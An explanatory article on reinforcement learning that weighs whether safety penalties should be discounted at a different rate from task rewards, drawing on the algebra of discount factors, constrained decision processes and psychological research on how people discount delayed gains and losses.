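# Should penalties and bonuses in AI training be discounted at different rates?

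## Rewards, penalties and discount factors in training objectives

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the results into numbers, and training adjusts the system to get higher numbers. Positive numbers usually represent progress on a task, and negative ones represent harm or a broken safety rule. Most versions of the method count future numbers but give them less weight the later they come, normally discounting rewards and penalties at the same rate. The question is whether safety penalties should instead shrink with delay faster or more slowly than task rewards do.

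### The basic terms

The *agent* is the system being trained, and the *environment* is whatever it interacts with. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the example of a drone that works as a flying base station for wireless users. At each step the drone is in some *state*, meaning the facts relevant to its next choice: its position, its battery level and the users' locations. It takes an *action*, such as moving or giving one user more bandwidth. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training is a search for a good policy. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the set-up is a *Markov decision process*.

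A *penalty*, or cost, is a number assigned to something the designer wants less of. Bista's drone receives reward for service quality and loses reward for energy use, collisions and constraint violations.

The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from now on. Bista illustrates the difference between reward and return with a drone that is hovering over a dense crowd of users with its battery running low. Staying there brings the highest reward at this step but may end the mission, so leaving to recharge can bring a higher return even though it reduces the immediate reward.

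The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward or penalty once for each step of delay. With r₀ for the reward now, r₁ for the reward one step later and so on, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of discounting. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. With γ = 0, only the reward at the present step counts.

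The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the *effective horizon* and is roughly the number of steps ahead that the return mostly covers, although about a third of the total weight lies beyond it. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the effective horizon is proportional to the number of steps a reward takes to lose half its value.

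| γ | Effective horizon | Steps until the weight halves | Weight after 10 steps | Weight after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 3 steps | 2 | 0.03 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 7 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Small changes to a discount factor near 1 matter far more than they appear to. The horizon is counted in steps, so its duration depends on how long a step lasts. For a robot that acts ten times a second, a horizon of 100 steps is ten seconds.

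### Two rates in one objective

Now give rewards and penalties separate discount factors, γ_r for task rewards and γ_c for safety penalties (the c is for cost). One more number is necessary, the *penalty weight* λ, which fixes how much one unit of penalty counts against one unit of reward at the same moment, with no delay. The two-rate objective is the expected value of

Σ γ_r^t · r_t − λ Σ γ_c^t · c_t

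where r_t and c_t are the reward and the penalty at step t, both sums run over all future steps, and γ_r and γ_c differ. If they are equal, the two sums merge into one and this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty subtracted from the reward.

Objectives that discount different rewards at different rates predate the interest in AI safety. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, published in 1994 by the mathematicians Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz, studies the sum of several discounted rewards, each with its own discount factor. Its suggested uses include investments and projects of different durations. In a later handbook chapter, *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz explain why the factors need not be equal. Production costs may fall as a workforce learns, the prices of computer parts fall at another rate, and money has its own interest rate. An objective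 that combines these quantities therefore has several discount rates. They also warn that this seemingly small change to the standard problem leads to quite different optimal behaviour.

The reason is visible in a line of algebra. One unit of penalty at delay t takes λγ_c^t away from the objective. One unit of reward at the same delay adds γ_r^t. Divide the one by the other, and a unit of penalty at delay t is worth

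λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t

units of reward at that delay. This is an exchange rate between safety and task success, and it is constant only when the two discount factors are equal. Otherwise it rises or falls by the same proportion with every step. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, arrives at the same ratio from axioms about rational choice: an agent that combines several objectives and sticks to its plans has to multiply the relative weight of two objectives by the ratio of their discount factors at every step.

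Suppose first that γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.7, so that the agent looks about 100 steps ahead for rewards and about 3 for penalties. The ratio γ_c/γ_r is about 0.707, so the weight of a penalty relative to a reward at the same step roughly halves every two steps and falls to about 1/32 of its starting value after ten. If λ is 20, the drone's designer has made a collision as bad as losing 20 units of service. But a collision ten steps ahead counts only as much as losing about 0.6 units of service at that step, so a policy that accepts the crash to gain one unit of service then scores better than a policy that avoids the crash and forgoes the service.

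With γ_r = 0.9 and γ_c = 0.99, delay instead increases the penalty's relative weight. The ratio γ_c/γ_r is 1.1, so the relative weight rises about 2.6 times after ten steps and about 117 times after fifty. This is because the reward shrinks faster than the penalty. At fifty steps, the penalty has shrunk to 0.61 of its undelayed value and the reward to 0.005. People usually show the same pattern, called the sign effect, in which they discount delayed gains more steeply than delayed losses.

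The formula applies to a penalty and a reward that arrive together, but many real hazards bring the benefit now and the harm later. For example, a drone that cuts a corner gains its reward at once and may hit something ten steps later. The reward has no delay, so γ_r drops out, and the later penalty has weight λγ_c^10, which is 0.03λ for γ_c = 0.7 and 0.90λ for γ_c = 0.99. An agent with γ = 0.7 for both rewards and penalties would give the crash the same small weight of 0.03λ. Some of the apparent problem with using two rates therefore comes from a short safety horizon. The effect specific to unequal rates is that the relative weight of penalties and rewards changes with delay, so the agent can reverse its own plans as future events get closer.

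### A difference in rate is not a difference in weight

Raising λ and raising γ_c both tend to make an agent more careful, but they work differently. λ multiplies every penalty by the same amount, whatever its delay, whereas γ_c determines how the multiplier changes with each step of delay.

Increasing the penalty weight λ can cancel a difference in discount rates at only one delay. If the designer of the earlier drone, with γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.7, notices that it ignores collisions ten steps away, multiplying λ by 32 restores the intended balance at ten steps. But this also makes a collision on the next step count about 23 times as much as intended, which may well make the drone avoid moving, while a collision twenty steps away still counts for about 1/32 of the intended amount.

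Loss aversion is the tendency to give more weight to avoiding a loss than to seeking a gain of the same size. Researchers have built it into agents with several objectives by passing each objective's value through a curve that is steeper for losses. One such curve, SFELLA (split-function exponential log-loss aversion), turns a positive value x into ln(x + 1) and a negative one into 1 − e^(−x). A gain of 1 becomes 0.69 and a loss of 1 becomes −1.72, so the loss weighs about 2.5 times as much. For a gain and a loss of 2, the ratio is almost 6.

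In one of the test tasks, the agent carries bottles along a corridor. It earns 25 points for each delivery and loses one point for each step, and a separate safety score goes down when a dropped bottle lies on the floor. Both objectives had a discount factor of 1, which means no discounting, so the loss-averse agent gave a broken bottle the same weight whether the breakage was one step ahead or twenty. Other tasks in the same set used a discount factor of 0.9 for every objective.

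When the curve is applied to values that discounting has already shrunk, a distant loss falls closer to zero, where the curve is gentler. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 2 units seven steps away would outweigh an equal gain at that delay by about 2.4 to 1, compared with almost 6 to 1 with no delay. This change in the ratio comes from the curvature, so a plain multiplier such as λ does not produce it. In either case, evidence that people dislike losses more than they like gains does not show how fast the dislike should fade with delay.

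### What a discount factor can stand for

Whether two discount rates make sense depends partly on what γ means. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists the three meanings it has in the literature.

A discount factor can express a preference, in that whoever sets the objective values a good thing more if it comes sooner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this reading, which is the economists', to Tjalling Koopmans. In 1960 he derived a single constant factor from the assumptions that people prefer earlier rewards to otherwise equal later ones and that their choices depend on relative delays, not calendar dates. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that reinforcement learning adopted fixed discounting for practical reasons and that nobody had established it as a model of human preferences.

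The discount factor γ can reflect the chance that the process ends. If a drone has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, the chance that it is still flying after t steps is 0.99^t, so even an agent with no impatience will multiply the reward at step t by 0.99^t when adding up its expected rewards. *Why wait?* (2026) connects this interpretation with life history theory in biology, where 1−γ corresponds to a death rate. Unequal factors would then mean that rewards and penalties stop for different reasons, at different rates.

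A discount factor can also be a device for making learning easier. A γ below 1 keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. Lowering γ also speeds up calculation, because in the standard planning methods that Chen and colleagues analyse, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in line with the effective horizon. Distant rewards are hard to estimate, so ignoring some of them can help. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports as a general observation that agents built on neural networks perform much more stably with a lower γ, even on tasks whose true objective has no discounting.

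In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) use separate symbols for the discount factor that defines the task and the one inside the learning algorithm. They generated 1,000 small random tasks on a four-by-four grid and tested how well an algorithm could estimate long-run value as defined by γ = 0.99. With little data, the estimates were more accurate when the algorithm used a lower γ. This is partly because, as they prove for a common family of learning methods, lowering γ has the same effect as adding a term that penalizes large value estimates (along with some rescaling), which reduces the errors that a small sample produces.

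A discount factor can fail to match anyone's preferences and still be the right setting for the algorithm, and the same is true of separate discount factors for rewards and penalties. A designer who discounts penalties more steeply than rewards (γ_c < γ_r) may believe that late harms matter less than late benefits, or may only have found that late harms are harder to predict, and the objective is the same in both cases.

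### Where the penalty goes

The two-rate objective, which subtracts penalties from rewards, is one of three common arrangements, and the penalty's discount factor has a different role in each.

*Subtraction* puts everything on one scale, as in Bista's drone formula. Enough reward can always buy a penalty, and λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t is the price.

A *constrained Markov decision process* separates rewards from penalties by having the agent maximise its expected discounted reward while keeping its expected discounted cost within a set limit, or *budget*. The usual version, set out in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a single γ for both sums, but the mathematics doesn't require this. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors*, another paper by Feinberg and Shwartz, gives an algorithm for using different factors, and *Stationary Deterministic Policies for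 Constrained MDPs* brought the idea into AI research, with several factors in the objective and in the constraints. The discount factor for costs, γ_c, determines how much of the budget a late harm uses. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and a policy is certain to cause one violation of size 1, ten steps from now. With γ_c = 0.7, the violation uses 0.03 and the policy is acceptable. With γ_c = 0.99, it uses 0.90 and the policy is far over the limit.

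A *test on each action* rules out any action that breaks a condition when the agent takes it. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) states the condition as a quantity that must stay at or above zero at every step. Multiplying that quantity by the positive factor γ^k at step k does not change its sign, so discounting the penalty has no effect on this kind of test.

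The discount rate still matters when a constraint covers future harm. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a constraint that falls between an overall budget and a test on each action. After every history the agent could reach, the discounted cost from that point onward must stay below a threshold for the current state. This prevents the agent from offsetting a dangerous stretch with safe behaviour elsewhere, which a single overall budget allows. But because later costs are discounted, a steep enough discount could let an agent heading towards a serious harm twenty steps away pass the check at every step until the harm was close.

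## How people discount losses, gains and different goods

Psychologists and economists measure how steeply people discount by offering them choices between an amount now and an amount later. Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer (2024) describe the usual procedure in *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*. The researcher might begin by asking whether someone would rather have $100 now or $100 in 30 days, and people generally take the money now. The researcher then lowers the immediate amount to $90, $80 and so on until the person would rather wait. If they would take $80 now but would wait rather than take $70, then $100 in 30 days is worth about $75 to them today, which is called their *indifference point*. Repeating the questions with other delays gives more indifference points, and a curve through them shows how value falls with delay.

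The formula that researchers most often fit to the curve is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the later amount, D is the delay, V is what the later amount is worth today, and k is the discount rate. A larger k means steeper discounting. As an invented example, suppose someone discounts gains at k = 0.05 a month and losses at k = 0.01 a month. A gain of 100 a year away is then worth 100/1.6, or 62.5, while a loss of 100 a year away still counts as 100/1.12, or about 89.

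This curve is a hyperbola, so it drops quickly at first and then flattens. A discount factor γ instead removes the same fraction of the value at every step. *Temporal Discounting of Losses* (Hardisty, 2011) reports that the hyperbola usually fits people's choices better.

It is easy to interpret k backwards for losses. A person with a high k wants to put losses off, because a fine due next year matters little to them now. A person who pays now to avoid a slightly larger fine later has a low k, and one who would rather lose $100 today than $100 in a year has a negative k.

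Measured discount rates also depend on how people are asked. Hardisty and three co-workers compared lists of choices with *matching*, in which people name the later amount that would be as good as $300 now. Their 516 participants found the lists easier, and answers on the lists better predicted decisions with real consequences, such as smoking. But the amounts on a list, and their order, shifted the measured rates. A single discount rate therefore means little by itself, and a comparison between gains and losses is more trustworthy when both rates were measured the same way.

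### The sign effect

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people about money they could collect now or later, and about a traffic ticket they could pay now or later. Their discount rates for gains were three to ten times those for losses, according to *Are Impulsive Decisions Always Irrational?* (Heilman, Kusev and colleagues, 2021). Many later experiments have also found this gap, called the sign effect, but its size varies with the amounts and with how researchers ask the question.

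Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, asked 65 people to imagine winning $250 in a lottery and getting a $250 parking fine, each with the option of a different sum a year later. The average discount rate (k) was 0.35 a year for the win and 0.06 for the fine. At those rates, winning $250 now is about as good as winning $337.50 in a year, while losing $250 now is about as bad as losing $265 in a year.

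In that experiment, everyone answered questions about both gains and losses. Appelt, Hardisty and Weber (2011), in *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses*, gave each of 607 people only one scenario, so nobody could compare the two. Some people chose between a gift certificate now and one for a different amount in three months. The others chose between paying a parking fine now and paying a different amount in three months. The average discount rate (k) was 1.14 a year for gains and 0.28 for losses.

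The size of the gap depended on what people expected to happen by default. Some participants expected the gain or loss now and could delay it, while others expected it in three months and could bring it forward. The first group discounted gains more steeply than the second, and losses less steeply. Appelt and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people think first of reasons for the default, which makes reasons for the alternative harder to think of. When they told participants to list the reasons for the alternative first, the effect of the default disappeared. So some of the difference between discount rates for gains and losses can come from the wording of the question.

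The leading psychological explanation of the sign effect is dread. Hardisty concludes that people dislike waiting for a loss more than they enjoy waiting for a gain. People want gains soon but also enjoy anticipating them, and the impatience is usually stronger. With losses, some people prefer to postpone the pain and others prefer to get it over with. The economist George Loewenstein found an extreme case, which Heilman and colleagues also describe. People would pay substantially more to avoid an imaginary electric shock in one year or ten years than to avoid one in the immediate future.

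*The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting*, by Molouki, Hardisty and Caruso, reports six studies with a total of 1,077 participants. The studies tested the role of emotion by comparing future events with past ones. The sign effect was stronger for future events, and this difference was associated with how people felt while anticipating or remembering the event. The researchers ruled out loss aversion, uncertainty and several other explanations. This supports the dread account, because people dread only losses that are still to come.

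The averages also hide a large minority who don't discount losses at all. In Hardisty and Weber's first experiment, 28% of people had a zero or negative k for the fine, meaning they did not care when they paid or preferred to pay early. No one had a zero or negative k for the lottery win. The sign effect remained when the researchers excluded zero and negative values, so this minority alone does not explain it.

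### Large amounts, effort and imaginary money

People discount small gains more steeply than large ones, which researchers call the magnitude effect. Thaler's respondents wanted, on average, $60 in a year in place of $15 now, or four times as much, but only $4,000 in place of $3,000. Summarising earlier work, *When immediate losses are followed by delayed gains* (Estle, Green and Myerson, 2019) reports that the size of a loss has little effect on how steeply people discount it. If both patterns hold, the discount rates for gains and losses should get closer as the amounts grow.

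Four earlier experiments had found that people discounted delayed gains significantly more steeply than delayed losses only when the amounts were small. Mizak, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Gain-loss asymmetry in delay and effort discounting of different amounts*, replicated this with four amounts and found no evidence of a gap at the larger ones. They also tested how much value an outcome loses when it requires physical or mental effort instead of a delay. With mental effort, they found no evidence of a gap. With physical effort, people discounted losses more steeply than gains for the smallest amount, and there was no gap for larger amounts. The sign effect thus seems specific to delay and does not extend to effort.

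The magnitude effect is also disputed. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2011) found only a small effect in a representative sample of adult Danes. It disappeared when they included choices in which both options were delayed, which suggests that it depends on one option being available immediately.

Recent work mostly supports the older findings, though sometimes only weakly. In *A systematic review of delay discounting among workers*, Escobar and Vega Valero (2026) reviewed 16 studies of 2,826 workers and report that both the sign effect and the magnitude effect appeared consistently. However, their summary of the designs lists only one study that varied whether the outcome was a gain or a loss, so the review provides less evidence for the sign effect than its size suggests.

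Zheng, Guan and Shi (2026), in *Time and amount attributes exert distinct neural influences on gain and loss*, asked 40 students about gains and losses of ¥1,000 at delays from one week to 25 years. They measured discounting by the area under the discounting curve, which is 1 for someone who ignores delay and close to 0 for someone who cares only about the present. The area averaged 0.48 for losses and 0.40 for gains. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .050), in a one-tailed test for a difference in the expected direction.

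The same students played a guessing game while electrodes recorded their brain activity. About 0.3 seconds after the result, the brain's response to both gains and losses varied with the delay. By about 0.5 seconds, the response to a gain reflected the amount and the delay combined. With losses, the amount had no detectable linear effect until at least 0.6 seconds. People may therefore evaluate delayed losses somewhat differently from delayed gains, although the timing of a brain response doesn't establish a discount rate.

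Almost all the losses in this research are imaginary, because, as Appelt and colleagues explain, it is difficult to take money from participants at a later date and to get ethics boards to agree to it. They defend the method by citing studies in which people discounted real and imaginary gains at the same rate, and a meta-analysis of risky choices in which using real money did not affect gains and losses differently. Both points are reasonable, but neither comes from a direct test of delayed losses with real money.

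Zheng and colleagues came closer than most researchers to imposing a real delayed loss. For the loss rounds of the guessing game, they gave each student ¥60 and said the student would have to return part of it on a set date. At the end they offered to settle immediately, and all 40 students accepted, so nobody experienced a delayed loss.

### Results that point the other way

Some papers report that people discount losses *more* steeply than gains. In two of them the disagreement comes from the scoring.

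Heilman and colleagues gave 84 people a standard set of 27 choices about gains and 85 others the same choices about losses. One choice was between losing $54 today and losing $55 in 117 days. The researchers scored losing $54 today as impulsive, with a high discount rate (k), because taking $54 today is impulsive when the money is a gain. But someone who pays $54 today to avoid paying $55 later has hardly discounted the later loss, so by the usual convention the answer indicates a low k.

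*The effects of materialism and ego depletion on intertemporal choice* (Pei, Yu and Zhao, 2022) has the same problem. It describes a "reverse sign effect" among 65 students, who chose the delayed option less often for losses than for gains, so they often preferred a smaller loss now to a larger one later. Both papers are evidence that many people prefer to take losses early, which is compatible with the usual sign effect and partly explains it.

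The largest reported reversal comes from a brain-imaging study, *Gain-loss asymmetry in neural correlates of temporal discounting* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2016). The average discount rate, k, was 2.13 a month for losses and 0.28 for gains. At those rates, a loss of 100 a month away would count as only 32, and a gain of 100 as 78. But the reported statistics imply only 18 participants, whose rates for losses ranged from 0.01 to 10. One person with a rate of 10 accounts for about a quarter of the average loss rate. The difference was also not statistically significant among participants who scored high on approach motivation, a measure of how strongly rewards attract someone. The study is weak evidence against the results of experiments with hundreds or thousands of people.

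### Gains and losses in one choice

Most decisions outside the laboratory combine a gain with a loss. Smoking brings pleasure now and illness later, while exercise takes effort now and improves health later. An AI agent that takes a risk to earn a reward also faces both a gain and a possible loss, so it matters whether the sign effect holds when one choice involves both.

Mansell, Li and Hardisty (2024), in *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices*, recruited about 7,000 people online and analysed data from 5,814 of them. Each person made 17 choices in one of four versions of the task, all with a three-month delay. In the simplest version, people chose between receiving an amount from $25 to $105 today and receiving $100 in three months. The mixed version subtracted $25 today from both options, so "receive $50 today or $100 in three months" became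 "receive $25 today, or pay $25 today and receive $100 in three months". The difference between the two options stays the same, so someone who simply adds up the money should choose the same way in both versions. Reversing the signs in these two versions produced the other two, in which the delayed amount was a loss.

The table shows the average number of patient choices (a larger gain later or a smaller loss sooner). The last column converts this average into the amount today that is equivalent to $100 in three months, after undoing the $25 shift.

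| Type of choice | Patient choices out of 17 | Equivalent of $100 in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Gains only | 10.3 | $74 |
| Loss now, gain later | 11.3 | $79 |
| Gain now, loss later | 13.5 | $90 |
| Losses only | 13.7 | $91 |

How much people discounted a delayed amount depended mostly on whether it was a gain or a loss. A delayed gain of $100 was worth $74 to $79 today, while a delayed loss of $100 counted as $90 or $91, whether or not the choice also involved an immediate gain. A two-rate objective also discounts gains and losses differently.

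Estle and colleagues found that how steeply people discount a gain can depend on the loss that comes with it. They asked students to value a delayed gain by itself and then the same gain after an immediate loss. When the gain was larger than the loss, such as paying $60 now to receive $80 later, students discounted the gain about as steeply as they did by itself, except perhaps at the smallest amount. When the loss was larger, such as paying $100 now to receive $80 later, they discounted the gain less steeply at all three amounts tested. No fixed pair of discount factors can reproduce this, because γ_r applies to a reward regardless of any penalty in the same plan.

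Questions about losses also confuse people. Mansell and colleagues excluded 189 participants from the losses-only group and 128 from the group with a gain now and a loss later because they seemed to have mistaken losses for gains. Only four people in the gains-only group made a comparable mistake. Patience measured in any of these ways correlated only weakly with real behaviour. Across 17 behaviours, including saving, smoking and dental visits, the average correlation was 0.10 for the gains-only questions, 0.09 for losses only and 0.05 for a gain now with a loss later.

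### Money, health, air and food

The standard economic model uses one discount rate for everything a person values. If people use different rates for different goods, what a penalty measures might justify giving it its own rate, even if people discount losses and gains alike.

Hardisty and Weber tested this in a second experiment with 118 people from parts of the United States with poor air quality. The participants made choices about money, about a temporary change in air quality and about a period of better or worse health, each with a delay of one year. These are the average values of k:

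| | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Air quality | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Health | 0.77 | −0.01 |

The discount rates for money and air quality did not differ significantly. Health differed from both, because people discounted health gains more steeply and health losses less. They considered 12 weeks of better health now equal to about 21 weeks of it a year from now, but 12 weeks of illness now as bad as 11.9 weeks of illness a year from now. Of the three goods, health is the closest to physical safety, and it had the widest gap between the discount rates for gains and losses.

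Still, the type of good mattered much less than whether it was a gain or a loss. In the first experiment, people who discounted monetary gains steeply also tended to discount gains in air quality steeply (a correlation of 0.68), but their discount rates for monetary gains and losses were not significantly correlated.

The first experiment also shows that the weight of a loss and its discount rate can vary separately. While 10% of people would have chosen three weeks of better air over receiving $250, 42% would have paid $250 to avoid three weeks of worse air. Hardisty and Weber interpret this as stronger loss aversion for the environment than for money, although the discount rates for the two were similar. In a training objective, the environmental loss would have a higher penalty weight λ and about the same γ_c.

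Other research has found that people discount some environmental goods differently from money. In *Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains but not Losses More*, Gong, Krantz and Weber compared Chinese and American participants. The participants discounted the environment's *use value*, the benefit people get from using it, more steeply than money. They discounted its *existence value*, the worth people place on its simply being there, at about the same rate as money. A single category such as "environment" can therefore include goods that people discount at different rates.

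Discount rates differ most clearly between money and things people consume. Rasmussen and colleagues review studies in which the options had equal cash value, and people discounted pizza, sweets, soft drinks and beer more steeply than money. People also discount drugs and sex more steeply than money, and the more tempting someone finds a snack, the more steeply they discount it. But a person who is impatient for one good tends to be impatient for others, so these studies partly measure a general trait.

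Much of this evidence comes from small groups of students in rich countries, but Ubfal (2015), in *How General Are Time Preferences?*, surveyed 2,442 people in a poor rural area of Uganda about 19 goods. An interviewer might offer a kilo of sugar today or 1.5 kilos in a month. If the person took the sugar today, the later offer rose to 2 kilos, then 2.5, and so on up to 3.5. For sugar, meat and *matooke* (a green plantain, the local staple), the median person agreed to wait at the second offer, which Ubfal converts to a discount rate of 0.75 a month. For money and all the other goods with reported results, the median person agreed to wait at the first offer, a rate of 0.25. Anyone with a rate between 0 and 0.5 would accept the first offer, so the survey could detect only large differences between goods.

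About half the sample had a higher discount rate for at least one of those three foods than for money and the other goods. These rewards were hypothetical, but a year later Ubfal repeated the questions for six goods with 449 of the same people and gave each person one of their choices. The average rates did not change significantly, and the same three foods had the highest. For every good, people also discounted small quantities more steeply than large ones.

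The difference between these foods and money disappeared, though, among traders and people who already had a lot of the food at home. Both groups have little reason to be more impatient for the food than for money. A trader can sell sugar that arrives later or buy some now, and a household with a full sack can eat from it and refill it when the delivery comes. This comparison is less secure than the main result, because Ubfal added it after a referee suggested it and both groups were a small share of the sample. But it suggests that people discount goods at different rates partly because some goods are harder to exchange than others. Earlier surveys in Zambia and Ethiopia, which compared cash with staples such as maize and wheat, had found no significant differences.

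### From human rates to discount factors

To turn a human discount rate into a discount factor, choose a step and ask which constant factor would produce the same total loss of value over the delay in the experiment. With one step per month, the averages above give these approximate values:

| Choice and delay | γ_r (gains) | γ_c (losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Gift certificate or parking fine, 3 months | 0.920 | 0.978 |
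| Gains only or losses only, 3 months | 0.905 | 0.969 |
| Lottery win or parking fine, 1 year | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| Better or worse health, 1 year | 0.954 | 1.001 |

In every row, γ_c is greater than γ_r, so a person who follows the usual pattern looks further ahead for penalties than for rewards. In the first row, the effective horizon is about 12 months for gains and about 45 months for losses. An agent with γ_c below γ_r has the opposite pattern. Among these studies, only the brain-imaging experiment with 18 people found that pattern.

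In the last row, γ_c is slightly above 1 because the average participant found a later illness very slightly worse than an immediate one. A training objective with no fixed end can't use that value, since its discount factors have to stay below 1. A designer who wanted to copy people's attitude to illness would have to choose a γ_c just below 1.

Two fixed discount factors also exaggerate the human gap between losses and gains at long delays. With the invented rates from the start of this section, a loss a year away counts 1.43 times as much as an equal gain at the same delay. Under the hyperbolic formula, the ratio rises to 3.2 at ten years and never exceeds 5, the ratio of the two values of k. Discount factors that match the same person at one year (γ_r = 0.962 and γ_c = 0.991 a month) give a ratio of about 35 at ten years, and it keeps growing without limit.

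## Whether human and economic practice gives a reason for two rates

The experiments suggest an argument for looking further ahead for penalties than for rewards (γ_c > γ_r). It has four premises:

1. People discount delayed losses less steeply than delayed gains.
2. They do this because of what they value, or because it serves them well.
3. What serves people in this respect would also serve a trained agent.
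4. Two discount factors reproduce the human pattern.

The claim about what people do is the safest, at least for small amounts. Two discount factors reproduce the pattern only roughly, because a fixed factor discounts a $10 fine and a $10,000 fine at the same rate. A designer could match people's behavior at one delay and one amount, but not at others. That may not matter to someone who only wants to copy the direction of the pattern.

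Whether the pattern would also be useful for an agent depends on what causes it. If the leading explanation, dread, is right, waiting for a loss is unpleasant, and someone who pays a fine early does so to stop dreading it. A drone doesn't dread a collision, and neither do people who don't know it is coming. People who live under a flight path they think is dangerous may worry, but their worry is a separate harm, and the designer can add a penalty for it at the steps when they feel it. This is better than raising γ_c, which increases the weight of every late penalty whether or not anyone is worrying.

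The remaining claim is that the pattern reflects people's values or serves them well. In *Discounting future health*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses a similar claim, that people simply prefer health benefits to come sooner. Even if they do, she doubts that public bodies should defer to this preference, because it appears to be irrational. But the standard model with one constant rate was never meant as a guide to good decisions either. Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014) recount in *Rationalizing Decision-Making* that Paul Samuelson, who introduced the model in 1937, called its central assumption arbitrary and denied that it had any connection with welfare. So departing from a single rate is not automatically a mistake, and some researchers argue that a sensible decision-maker would show the sign effect.

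### The sign effect without a separate rate for losses

Ecologists often judge an animal's decisions by its reward rate, the total reward it collects divided by the time it takes. Early attempts to explain discounting this way failed. In some experiments every trial took the same time whatever the animal chose, so the larger reward always gave the higher rate, yet animals did not always choose it.

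Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2014), in *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*, proposed a version with a limited memory. The animal maximises its reward rate over a window that consists of the recent past, of length T, and the delay t until the next outcome. If it has been earning reward at an average rate of a, it has collected aT so far. Waiting for an outcome r brings the total to aT + r over a time of T + t. An immediate outcome v would bring it to aT + v over a time of T. The delayed outcome is worth whatever v makes the two rates equal, which is

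v = (r − at)/(1 + t/T)

The delay affects an outcome's value in two ways in this formula. The term *at* is the opportunity cost, which is what the animal would normally earn during the delay. Dividing by 1 + *t*/*T* accounts for the longer time over which the outcome is spread. The formula has no separate discount rate for losses.

Suppose an animal has been earning 0.5 units a minute for 20 minutes, and the next outcome is 4 minutes away. The opportunity cost of the wait is 2 units. A gain of 10 is worth (10 − 2)/1.2, or about 6.7, so the animal appears to discount it by a third. A loss of 10 is worth (−10 − 2)/1.2, or −10, so the animal appears not to discount it at all. The opportunity cost makes a gain smaller and a loss larger, and for a loss of 10 it exactly offsets the division by 1.2.

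Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, derive a formula of the same shape for an agent that maximises its reward rate over the long run. In their version, a is the reward rate outside the option under consideration and T is the time the agent spends outside it. They show that the sign effect disappears when the outside reward rate is zero and reverses when it is negative. The same numbers as before illustrate this:

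| Outcome in 4 minutes | Worth now if a = 0.5 | If a = 0 | If a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Loss of 10 | −10 | −8.3 | −6.7 |
| Gain of 100 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 85 |
| Loss of 100 | −85 | −83.3 | −81.7 |

The formula also explains why the gap between gains and losses narrows for larger amounts, as Mizak and others found with money. An opportunity cost of 2 matters much less beside 100 than beside 10. Losses smaller than aT, which is 10 here, count for more when they are delayed. A loss of 5 counts as 5.8 if it is four minutes away, so the animal would rather take it now, while it would rather postpone a loss of 20. Namboodiri and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose this way.

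People don't maximise their reward rate perfectly. According to Sutlief and colleagues, people and animals do well or nearly well when they decide whether to accept a single offer, but they too often choose a small reward soon over a larger one later. Sutlief and colleagues suggest that this is because people and animals give too little weight to the time they will spend outside the option they are considering.

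A more serious difficulty is that the basic formula assumes the animal can't collect other rewards while it waits. This assumption fits a predator stalking its prey much better than it fits a parking fine, because someone with a fine due next year goes on earning in the meantime. Namboodiri and colleagues cover rewards that arrive during the wait in an extension. I don't expect the account to explain all of the results with money. But it does show that the argument can't infer values from behaviour as it needs to, since an agent can appear to discount losses and gains differently without having two rates.

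If the gap between the two human discount rates comes from opportunity cost, a designer has a reason not to copy it. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent already accounts for what it gives up by waiting, because it compares the returns of its options, including whatever it could earn instead. Adding the gap through a higher γ_c would count opportunity cost twice.

### Losses depend on the baseline

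A separate problem with discounting by sign is that someone has to decide what counts as a loss. Greaves points out that whether a change is a cost or a benefit depends on what we treat as the status quo. She therefore considers it close to nonsensical to treat costs and benefits differently just because they are costs or benefits.

The same thing happens in reward design. One designer might subtract a point whenever a drone collides, while another might give it a point for every step without a collision. If the task never ends and there is one discount factor, these two schemes rank all policies identically, because they differ by one point at every step whatever the drone does. With γ_r = 0.9 for bonuses and γ_c = 0.99 for penalties, the rankings can differ. A collision twenty steps away lowers the drone's return by 0.82 points under the penalty scheme and 0.12 under the bonus scheme, so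 the drone's caution depends on how its designer described the same goal.

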